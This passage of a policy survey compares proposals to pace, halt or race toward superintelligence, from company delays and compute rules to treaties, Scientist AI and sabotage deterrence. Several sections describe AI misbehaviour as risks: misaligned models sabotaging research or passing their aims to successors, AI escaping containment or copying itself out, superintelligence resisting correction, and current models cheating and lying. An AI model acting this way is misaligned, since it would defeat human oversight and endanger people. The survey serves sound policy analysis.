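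Perplexity would need to be one measure among several because it describes the model at the end of pre-training and could miss later gains, such as those o1 made by reasoning for longer. Developers would also have to use the same text, divide it up in comparable ways and make sure no model had seen it during training. Perplexity gives no obvious way to tell how far a model is ahead of people, which OpenAI's proposed limits depend on.

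### What companies have done and what they have asked for

The companies have asked for much more than they have done so far.

| Who | Done | Asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Begun work with embedded evaluators, adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps improve the next, and delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks | A law based on the five principles, with a wait of 60 to 90 days, and coordination among democracies and with China |
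| OpenAI | Paused training after the Hugging Face incident and published internal perplexity measurements | Limits on superintelligence relative to people, and proof of safeguards before each threshold |
| Companies in the White House accord | Signed voluntary commitments on controls, audits and board oversight | No common request for a speed limit |

Anthropic's delay moves the start of pre-training from November to January. Landymore reports that the company wanted the time mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, and was not responding to a particular security incident. This is the clearest case of a company slowing itself down in advance, and it shows that competitive pressure leaves companies some choice.

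But six weeks is a short delay, and 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants in law. This gap fits the prisoner's dilemma, since a company loses less by waiting longer when its rivals have to wait too. It would also fit a company that was more worried about its lead than it admitted. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes the less generous view and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale.

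### Four ways to pace American companies

Lifland and colleagues are more specific than either company, though they wrote their proposals in less than a week and call them tentative. They think the US government could require pacing today with little preparation, but more preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. They offer four options and would start with the simplest, then move to better ones that are harder to run.

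The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on inference, which means running finished models, for outside customers. This would leave no computing power for training, so there would be little room to dispute whether a company was complying. A company could still try to hide some chips or send its own research through a friendly customer. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume.

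A more lasting rule would divide up each company's computing power. For example, at least 70% would go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. Auditors inside the company would check that it kept to these limits. The company would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so if it used that share to make its models more capable, it would be giving its discoveries to competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether each experiment was really about safety, which is often unclear.

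The simplest way around the minimum shares is to buy more chips. A company with a million chips could use 50,000 of them for its own purposes, and if it doubled the total it could use 100,000. The government would therefore measure capabilities and raise the minimum shares if progress was still too fast. To keep the limit at 50,000 chips in this example, it would have to cut the share left for the company's own use from 5% to 2.5%. But companies would then have a reason to make their models look weak. Lifland and colleagues suggest using some private tests and letting outsiders examine internal models. This should help against companies that train for the test, but it may be harder to catch a company that holds its model back.

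A suggested alternative to the shares is for the government to let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The wait in Amodei's proposal is two to three months. The rule would also delay the point at which a misaligned model was capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Enforcing it would require knowing when training finished and what counts as AI research. A company might keep improving an old model and claim that it was still the same one, or let its engineers use the newest model to write "product" software that also ran experiments.

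Lifland and colleagues regard a ceiling on risk as the ideal. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government might require it to stay below, say, 1% per month. A company could then choose a much less efficient but safer method, or advance quickly when it had strong evidence that this was safe. The level of the ceiling matters a great deal, because a company that ran a 1% risk every month would have an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year and a 45% chance within five years.

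No assessor can yet measure such a risk nearly this precisely, so a company could look for lenient assessors. Lifland and colleagues admit that the ceiling is more vulnerable than the other options to a malicious or incompetent government, because risk assessment is subjective. A rule about chips or dates is cruder, but a court can more easily tell whether a company has broken it.

### AI 2040: Plan A

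*How to pace the US frontier* begins with one country. The AI Futures Project had already published a much more ambitious scenario in July, in which the United States and China pace AI together. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project describes the scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to it, explains most of the steps:

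1. In the late 2020s, after several alarming advances, the United States proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts because it has similar fears, and because an enforced tie is better than losing the race.
2. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move almost all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect.
3. Developers have to make their research public, so companies and countries that are behind can catch up and nobody gains much from a secret discovery. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth.
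4. In the early 2030s, the existing companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both countries raise together.
5. In the mid-2030s, progress pauses at about the level of the most brilliant people. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment and other problems inside data centres designed to keep them from escaping.
6. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

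Although AI progress is slow in this plan's scenario, output still grows by more than 100% in some years, and every citizen receives a payment that starts at $25,000 in 2033.

The plan works only if several things go right. The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 300,000 hidden if there were 20 million. It calculates that a secret programme using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The plan has to finish before then, and before better algorithms let people train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers. The containment has to work against systems as clever as the best human experts, and the agreement has to last. The *Astral Codex Ten* essay notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, though the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades.

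Critics have questioned the open research in particular. If scientists can publish freely, somebody may publish a method so efficient that controls on large data centres no longer matter, and a published method cannot be withdrawn. The scenario's answer is that regulators would steer progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, and that companies would search less eagerly for discoveries they could not keep secret. The second part of this answer is weaker than the first, because AI researchers have made major advances without being able to keep them secret. Google, for example, published the design behind today's language models in 2017.

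Others ask why the two countries would not simply dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. The authors concede that this might work as well or better, but they worry that a hidden project would then gain a much larger advantage, because everyone else would have so little computing power.

Another objection is political. A reader commenting on the project's announcement thought the project assumed that American leaders would accept the idea of a race to superintelligence by 2028. Even if they did, the reader expected them to take over the AI companies instead of leaving them in private hands. The scenario partly addresses this by stipulating that America makes only good choices while other countries behave realistically. This makes it more useful as a standard for judging other plans than as evidence that governments would carry it out. The *Astral Codex Ten* essay recommends using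 it this way, by asking anyone with a different policy where that policy would lead.

### What pacing assumes

All these proposals assume that a small number of developers determine how fast the frontier moves. This is broadly true today, but the best open-weight models are only several months behind. If American companies waited nine months and nobody else did, some of their rivals might catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that a slower American frontier would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from through distillation (training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one) and less valuable technology to steal. A slower American frontier would do less to slow a rival that made its own discoveries.

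Most of the proposals also require a measure of capability that companies cannot easily manipulate. A waiting period requires less measurement than a capability ceiling, but somebody still has to decide which models are at the frontier. A single score is unlikely to be enough, because a model can be ordinary at most tasks and exceptionally good at a dangerous one.

Finally, people have to use the extra time well. Amodei thinks that even a year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The proposals differ in how far they would ensure that the time is used well. A rule that reserves 25% of computing power for published safety research requires companies to do such research, though the research might not be useful. A 60-day wait could pass without any additional safety tests unless the law specified what had to happen during it. Anthropic has at least said what its six-week delay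 is for, and its embedded evaluators could report whether the company used it that way.

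## The case for stopping superintelligence and building other kinds of AI

A year or two of extra time may not be enough to solve the alignment problem. Some people think it could take decades, and that nobody should build superintelligence in the meantime. Their proposals include an international halt and powerful AI designed to have no goals of its own. They all believe some systems are too dangerous to build now, however carefully companies test them and governments police their use.

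### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* from October 2025, asks governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The ban would end only with both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", so scientific consensus alone would not be enough. The institute did not specify how broad the consensus must be or who would measure public support.

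Many of the signatories agree on little else. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Meghan and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among the signatories. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In the organisers' own polling, which Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. A ban has broad appeal, but people who endorse a one-sentence statement may still disagree about the powers governments would need to enforce a ban.

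### Why some people expect extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most pessimistic case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim is that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

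The argument starts from the fact that nobody can read a model's aims from its weights or edit them directly, so a model can do well in training while having aims its developers did not intend. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who liked the taste of energy-rich food. Once people had the technology, they invented sweeteners that taste good and contain almost no energy. A superintelligence would likewise have options that its training never covered, and few of the aims it might have would require keeping people alive. It might kill them to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of something else. Engineers normally correct designs after accidents, but they could not do so here because nobody would survive.

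The least certain step in the argument is the one from flawed aims to extinction. A system with flawed aims might still let people correct it, or might be unable to overpower everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would not let people correct it and would be able to overpower everyone, but nobody can safely test whether they are right.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction, far below the book's near-certainty, would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. However, the risk without a halt should be compared with the risk that would remain under one, since the halt might collapse or somebody might build superintelligence in secret.

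### An off switch for AI development

Barnett and Scher argue for a halt by rejecting the three other scenarios they consider. A US national project could provoke sabotage or war. If private companies stay in charge, foreign spies are likely to steal their models. Mutual threats of sabotage might stop working if AI projects became easier to hide. They also think nobody can win the race, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it. Their whole argument depends on alignment being very hard, which they assume rather than argue at length.

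They accept that governments are not ready to halt AI development, so they first ask for an "off switch": the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments would need to decide who can order a shutdown, be able to monitor large computing facilities, protect models and research secrets from theft, and plan for emergencies such as an AI copying itself out of its developer's computers.

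Barnett and Scher describe a halt with up to three stages. Governments would deal with any immediate emergency, then pause dangerous work for months or years while they negotiated, and then agree on a moratorium that might last for decades. The United States could pause first and use its lead to negotiate, if that lead was large enough. During the moratorium, people could still use narrow AI in biology and medicine, and countries might run one cautious research project together, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN. The halt would end when people had justified confidence that further development would not cause a catastrophe.

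People who doubt that AI will cause extinction could still support an off switch, since it would also help against terrorists and runaway systems. But it only works if someone uses it in time, and a false alarm would be expensive. Countries have banned biological weapons and phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but Barnett and Scher admit that these are imperfect precedents because AI will be extremely useful, economically and militarily, before progress has to stop.

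### A draft agreement

The two of them later drafted an agreement with colleagues (Scher et al.). The United States and China would lead it, and it would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model.

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 | Allowed without approval |

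The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. This limit would have prevented the training of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, and companies could develop specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

The agreement would also ban some research, because better methods let developers do more with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 4 × 10^23 in five years, which is under the limit. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The agreement would stop researchers from looking for more capable general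 methods, whereas the AI Futures Project's plan would have them publish their work.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers might need a years-long record of success and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. These conditions are more specific than those in the Statement on Superintelligence, but people would still have to judge whether success with weaker systems was good evidence about a much stronger one.

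### If alignment improves step by step

AI companies hope to reach superintelligence in small steps, with each model helping to align the next. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that this cannot work. He imagines a fern that persuades a first-grader to look after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step may seem to succeed, but General Motors will not end up doing what the fern wants.

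Whether the intended aims survive depends on how reliably each generation of AI passes them on to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten generations separate today's models from superintelligence. If each has a 95% chance of passing on the aims, they have about a 60% chance of surviving all ten steps. If each has a 99.9% chance, that rises to about 99%. People can also inspect and retrain each model before building the next.

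Scher and colleagues reply that the early models may not be clever enough to solve the alignment problem, and that models clever enough to solve it may already be dangerous. They expect the hardest problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They also point out that users can still trick today's models into ignoring their safeguards, and that the models cheat on tasks and lie. These faults show that developers have not solved easier versions of the alignment problem, but they don't show that it can't be solved. Scher and colleagues accept that the step-by-step plan might work if companies were much more cautious.

 

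The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio takes a more moderate view. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he conceded that nobody can guarantee that the companies' current approaches will fail. He objects to them because he considers even a 1% chance of disaster unacceptable. Steady progress on alignment would therefore weaken the case for a ban lasting decades, but would still leave good reason to stop before mistakes became irreversible.

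### Developing protection first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 as a principle for governments and research funders. The order of inventions matters because a vaccine that is ready before an engineered virus can save many more people than one that arrives a year later. Funders can also speed up work on safer substitutes for dangerous technologies.

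Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applied similar reasoning to AI in 2023. His proposal, defensive acceleration, is to invest heavily in technologies that favour defenders. It requires no ban or worldwide agreement, so any country or company can start immediately.

Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can always keep up, especially against biological weapons, which seem much easier to use than to stop. Scher and colleagues add that even where defenders eventually win, AI might learn to attack power grids and banks before anyone has used it to secure them all. These are good reasons not to rely on defence alone. But halting development would leave today's models in use, including open-weight ones, so the world would need better defences with or without a halt.

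### Separating autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre wants to keep AI as a tool. He thinks the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing tasks very well). The table applies his rule to some examples.

| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding program for auctions | Yes | No | No |
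| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | No | No | Yes |
| Simple personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No |
| System that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial general intelligence in Aguirre's sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers of a system with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. In some cases executives could be criminally liable. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could reliably control it. Aguirre would add licences, court orders to stop dangerous work, and caps on computation. His initial cap is 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit in the draft agreement.

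Liability could take effect sooner than a treaty, and it gives companies a reason to choose safer designs. But it is a poor remedy for extinction, because no one would survive to sue. Aguirre agrees that preventing large-scale risks ultimately requires regulation.

Aguirre believes that tools could provide nearly everything people want from AI. One such tool, the protein model AlphaFold, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. However, some tools are dangerous without being autonomous or general. He would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive.

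### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a general and highly capable system that would explain the world without trying to change it. Researchers could use it to generate hypotheses, check the actions of other AI systems, and help build more capable AI safely.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how it would work:

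1. Software labels the training data. It records most text only as a claim that somebody made, and reserves the label of fact for such things as proofs, program outputs and direct measurements.
2. The model learns to explain these records and to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation may be that they share a false belief.
3. Separate code passes questions to the model and decides whether to release its answers.

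The model's estimate Q(y | x) should approach P(y | x, D), the probability that statement y is true in context x, given the training data D. Developers never reward the model for what happens after it answers, whereas a chatbot rewarded for pleasing people can learn to flatter or deceive them.

Before releasing an answer, the code uses the model to estimate the probability of harm, p, if the system answers and if it stays silent. It then compares the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of the two cases. Suppose p is 1% if the system stays silent and 5% if it answers. The log-odds are about −4.595 and −2.944, a difference of 1.65. If people have set the limit for this difference at 1, the system withholds the answer.

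Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible predictors would do this, and that nothing in the training favours those few. But they specify only what the labelling software must achieve, and don't have a finished method for achieving it. Their proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse by people, or agents built from the predictor.

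### Turning a tool into an agent

Building such an agent could be fairly simple. A program could query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, and repeat. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to prevent people from easily making a very general and capable system autonomous. He suggests limiting the system's ability to plan, or training it to avoid questions about what to do.

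Bengio now intends to build an agent. He told 80,000 Hours that he would train the part that chooses actions together with the part that predicts harm, so that the action-choosing part would not learn to exploit the harm predictor's mistakes. He expects similar mathematics to show that this is safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agents as a subject of current research at the nonprofit, where Bengio is scientific director.

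Even if Bengio succeeds, somebody could remove the safeguards or, as he says, tell the AI to fend for itself. A safe design therefore cannot replace rules about who may hold the weights and what software they may connect to the model. Publishing the weights of a powerful predictor would make those rules very hard to enforce.

### Competing with agents

Companies have strong reasons to prefer agents. Bengio has called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible", according to Fortune (2026). An adviser that waits for a person to act will often be slower than an agent, and that delay could matter a great deal in business or war.

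Bengio argues that companies would choose a safe system if it was equally capable, and that his system could reuse most of their existing technology. He expects it to reason better than current models, but he has yet to show this at scale. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million, enough for a demonstration but far too little to train a frontier model. It plans to train small models from scratch and to adapt larger existing ones, though the mathematical guarantee doesn't hold for adapted models. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that critics doubt the method would be as sound in practice as in theory and fear it will arrive too late.

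The predictor could find a market sooner as a monitor for other companies' agents. A monitor as large as the agent would roughly double the computing cost, which some companies might accept. Monitoring would make agents safer without replacing them. Tools are more likely to replace agents if the law makes agents expensive or illegal, as Aguirre proposes, so which design companies choose may depend on legal restrictions.

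### Who would enforce a ban

Under the draft agreement, an executive council would make the main decisions, and its first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The council's members would therefore need to bring in other countries, by offering security and access to AI or by threatening sanctions. Inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips, and governments would look for banned work by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence services. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could disrupt the attempt by other means. Scher and colleagues do not specify these, but they refer to past interventions over arms control, so force seems possible.

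Such powers could help an authoritarian government watch scientists and control computing. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as protections. They also reply that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. This danger is greatest if alignment succeeds, whereas their main argument is that it will probably fail. Neither argument will persuade people who are optimistic about alignment and trust the companies' leaders.

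### Drawing the line in time

A halt works best if it begins before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, and its owner would be under great pressure to use it. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, so Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit on training, even though it would forbid many harmless models. They want to stop before AI can automate AI research. That point is already hard to identify, because companies use AI to speed up the development of its successors.

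A ban on superintelligence would also do little about a weaker model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or about the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Supporters can reasonably answer that the ban is meant for the one danger nobody could recover from, and that other laws can deal with the rest.

Secret projects are the hardest problem for both the halt and the rule against combining the three properties. If intelligence agencies suspected that a hidden laboratory was close to superintelligence, leaders might have to decide whether to trust the agreement to stop it or to leave the agreement and try to build superintelligence first.

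## The case for staying ahead of rivals

Some people think a democracy should never depend on such an agreement. They expect somebody to build very powerful AI regardless of any treaty, so they care most about who builds it first. If a democracy holds back while an authoritarian state carries on, the authoritarian state will have the strongest AI and decide how to use it. A democracy that is well ahead can slow down later, when the systems are most dangerous, without falling behind.

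### The argument of *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists and engineers might fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of an Iraqi army of about the same size. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let a country find and disable its rival's nuclear weapons.

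Aschenbrenner did not expect China to stay behind. It could already make adequate AI chips, and it had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. It could also steal American methods, because AI companies guarded them badly. If a dictator got superintelligence first, the dictatorship might become permanent, since robot soldiers and police would never refuse an order or join a coup. He said he favoured democracy because he did not know what the right values were, and wanted societies that could argue and correct their mistakes.

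His argument about safety also depends on the size of the lead. Developers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of their computing power to alignment research. A country that was two years ahead could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead. A country that was only two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it probably wouldn't stop.

Aschenbrenner did not think a treaty could replace a lead. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a few hidden ones would have made little difference. With AI, a country that secretly broke a treaty might gain a decisive advantage within months. He wanted a deal eventually, but only once the United States was clearly winning. It would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and they would accept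 safety rules in return.

Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in this subject. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that he launched an AI investment fund alongside the essays. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds them more reliable on computing and energy than on politics. For example, he expected the government to tighten security as AI advanced, but it loosened export controls. This error is significant because his plan relies on governments reacting as he predicted.

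### A national project

The most ambitious way to stay ahead is for the US government to run frontier development itself. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that a congressional commission on China recommended a similar approach in 2024, with a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Supporters of a single national project can reasonably argue that it would make AI development safer. The project could apply the same safeguards to all its models and protect the weights as military secrets. It could also pause for tests without losing customers to another American company. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, accept that it would centralise safeguards and limit the spread of dangerous AI.

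But they list seven things the project would have to do: keep its lead, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome technical limits, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from using it to seize power. Suppose, to use an invented number, that it had a 90% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others. Its chance of succeeding at all seven would be only 48%. Supporters could reply that leaving AI to private companies carries many of the same dangers, and that no other plan is certain to work.

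### Fewer rules at home, more abroad

People who want to stay ahead usually oppose rules that would slow their own country's developers. They still want the government to intervene in development by restricting rivals' access to chips, protecting companies' secrets and perhaps directing research.

President Trump took roughly this position in autumn 2026. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. Eleven days later, before a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, he said that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

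In November Trump was more open to regulation. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He wrongly added that China had no such restrictions; it has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes a rule that his own Commerce Department had issued only days earlier. It would require data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence before exporting advanced American AI chips to customers there. The aim is to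 stop China from using American chips in other countries' data centres.

These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump judges each rule by its effect on the American lead. He has not said how much of that lead he would give up for safety, or which guardrails he would accept. But a two-week safety test should be acceptable by this standard if the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated.

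### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that tries to dominate the world with AI gives its rivals a reason to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect rivals to use sabotage. They argue that a superintelligence project would threaten other states whatever its outcome, because a country that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate the rest.

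They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return. States could respond to a threatening project in increasingly serious ways:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and files.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the weights, so that the model turns out badly.
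3. Hackers openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. The armed forces attack the data centre or its power plant.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They hope the threat of sabotage alone would make states give up their bids for dominance, which could delay superintelligence. To reduce the risk of a mistake, they want states to explain in advance what they would do, build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors check that ordinary AI services are harmless. They would also discourage states from burying their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

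The strategy Hendrycks and colleagues propose leaves room for competition. They want countries to make more chips at home and use AI in their armed forces, while keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. Governments would license and track advanced chips, which could also report their own location and stop working if smugglers moved them. But they doubt that AI companies can keep out the best foreign intelligence services without years of work and the loss of many Chinese researchers. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which requires much better security soon. Hendrycks and colleagues also think China's satellites would spot a superintelligence project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

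Barnett and Scher doubt that the standoff would be stable. Each project's security would have to stop terrorists but still let rival governments watch the project and disrupt it. Deciding when to act is also harder than it was with nuclear weapons, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, while a training run meant to produce superintelligence might look much like one for a better office assistant. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

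Inspections would reduce this danger, but countries that agree to inspect each other's data centres have already done some of the hardest work needed for a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that the threat of sabotage would persuade countries to agree. They think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple mathematical model to show how competition can make AI less safe. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. It has three other main variables, and a number μ that sets how much capability matters:

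- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and μ. If μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and if it is low, a team can gain a lot by taking risks.
- **Safety (s)** is how careful a team chooses to be, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

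Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, and that one has a capability of 1.2 and the other 0.8. Their actions depend on what they know.

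If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level, s. Lowering it by a small ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). With μ = 2, e = 1 and n = 2, s is 1, so both teams are completely safe.

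If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), which here is half its capability. The stronger team chooses 0.6 and the weaker one 0.4. The stronger team wins by 0.6 to 0.4, with a 40% chance of disaster.

If both rivals know everything, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of only 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. If the leader were any more careful, its rival could win by dropping nearly all of its own precautions.

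The next table applies the model's formulas to all possible capabilities, not just this pair. It gives the average chance of disaster.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

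More enmity between teams raises the risk because they will accept more danger to avoid losing. More teams usually raise it too, since a team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by being careless. Knowing where they stand can also be harmful, because a team that knows it is behind cuts corners to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead.

Extra teams can, however, make the race safer if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

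The model supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a bigger lead allows more caution. But when everyone's capability is known, halving the enmity increases the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead, until safety reaches its maximum. A policy that lengthens a country's lead while making its rival more hostile might therefore achieve little. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

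The model simplifies by assuming that all teams have the same enmity and that none can steal or sabotage a rival's work or sign a binding agreement. In an online discussion of the paper, *ai arms race*, one reader suggested adding a government regulator. Another comment was that developers may have to make a system safe in some ways for it to work at all, in which case precautions would not always slow them down.

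The information in the model is also only about capability, so the model is a poor argument against embedded evaluators. These evaluators could confirm that a rival was keeping its safety promises, which could make an agreement possible. The model's percentages are not estimates of the real danger, because nobody knows how to measure enmity or μ for real AI companies.

### Does racing serve the winner?

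Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for the country most likely to win. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma like the one AI companies face, in which a country gets 2 points if both sides race and none if only its rival does. They then lower the score when both race to 1 point, because racing makes catastrophes more likely.

This change alone doesn't defeat the case for racing, since 1 point is still better than none. But if a race were worth −1, a country sure that its rival would race would do better to hold back. Whether to race depends on how likely a race is to end in extinction, and on how extinction compares with living under a rival's domination. People who expect alignment to be fairly easy will choose differently from those who expect it to fail.

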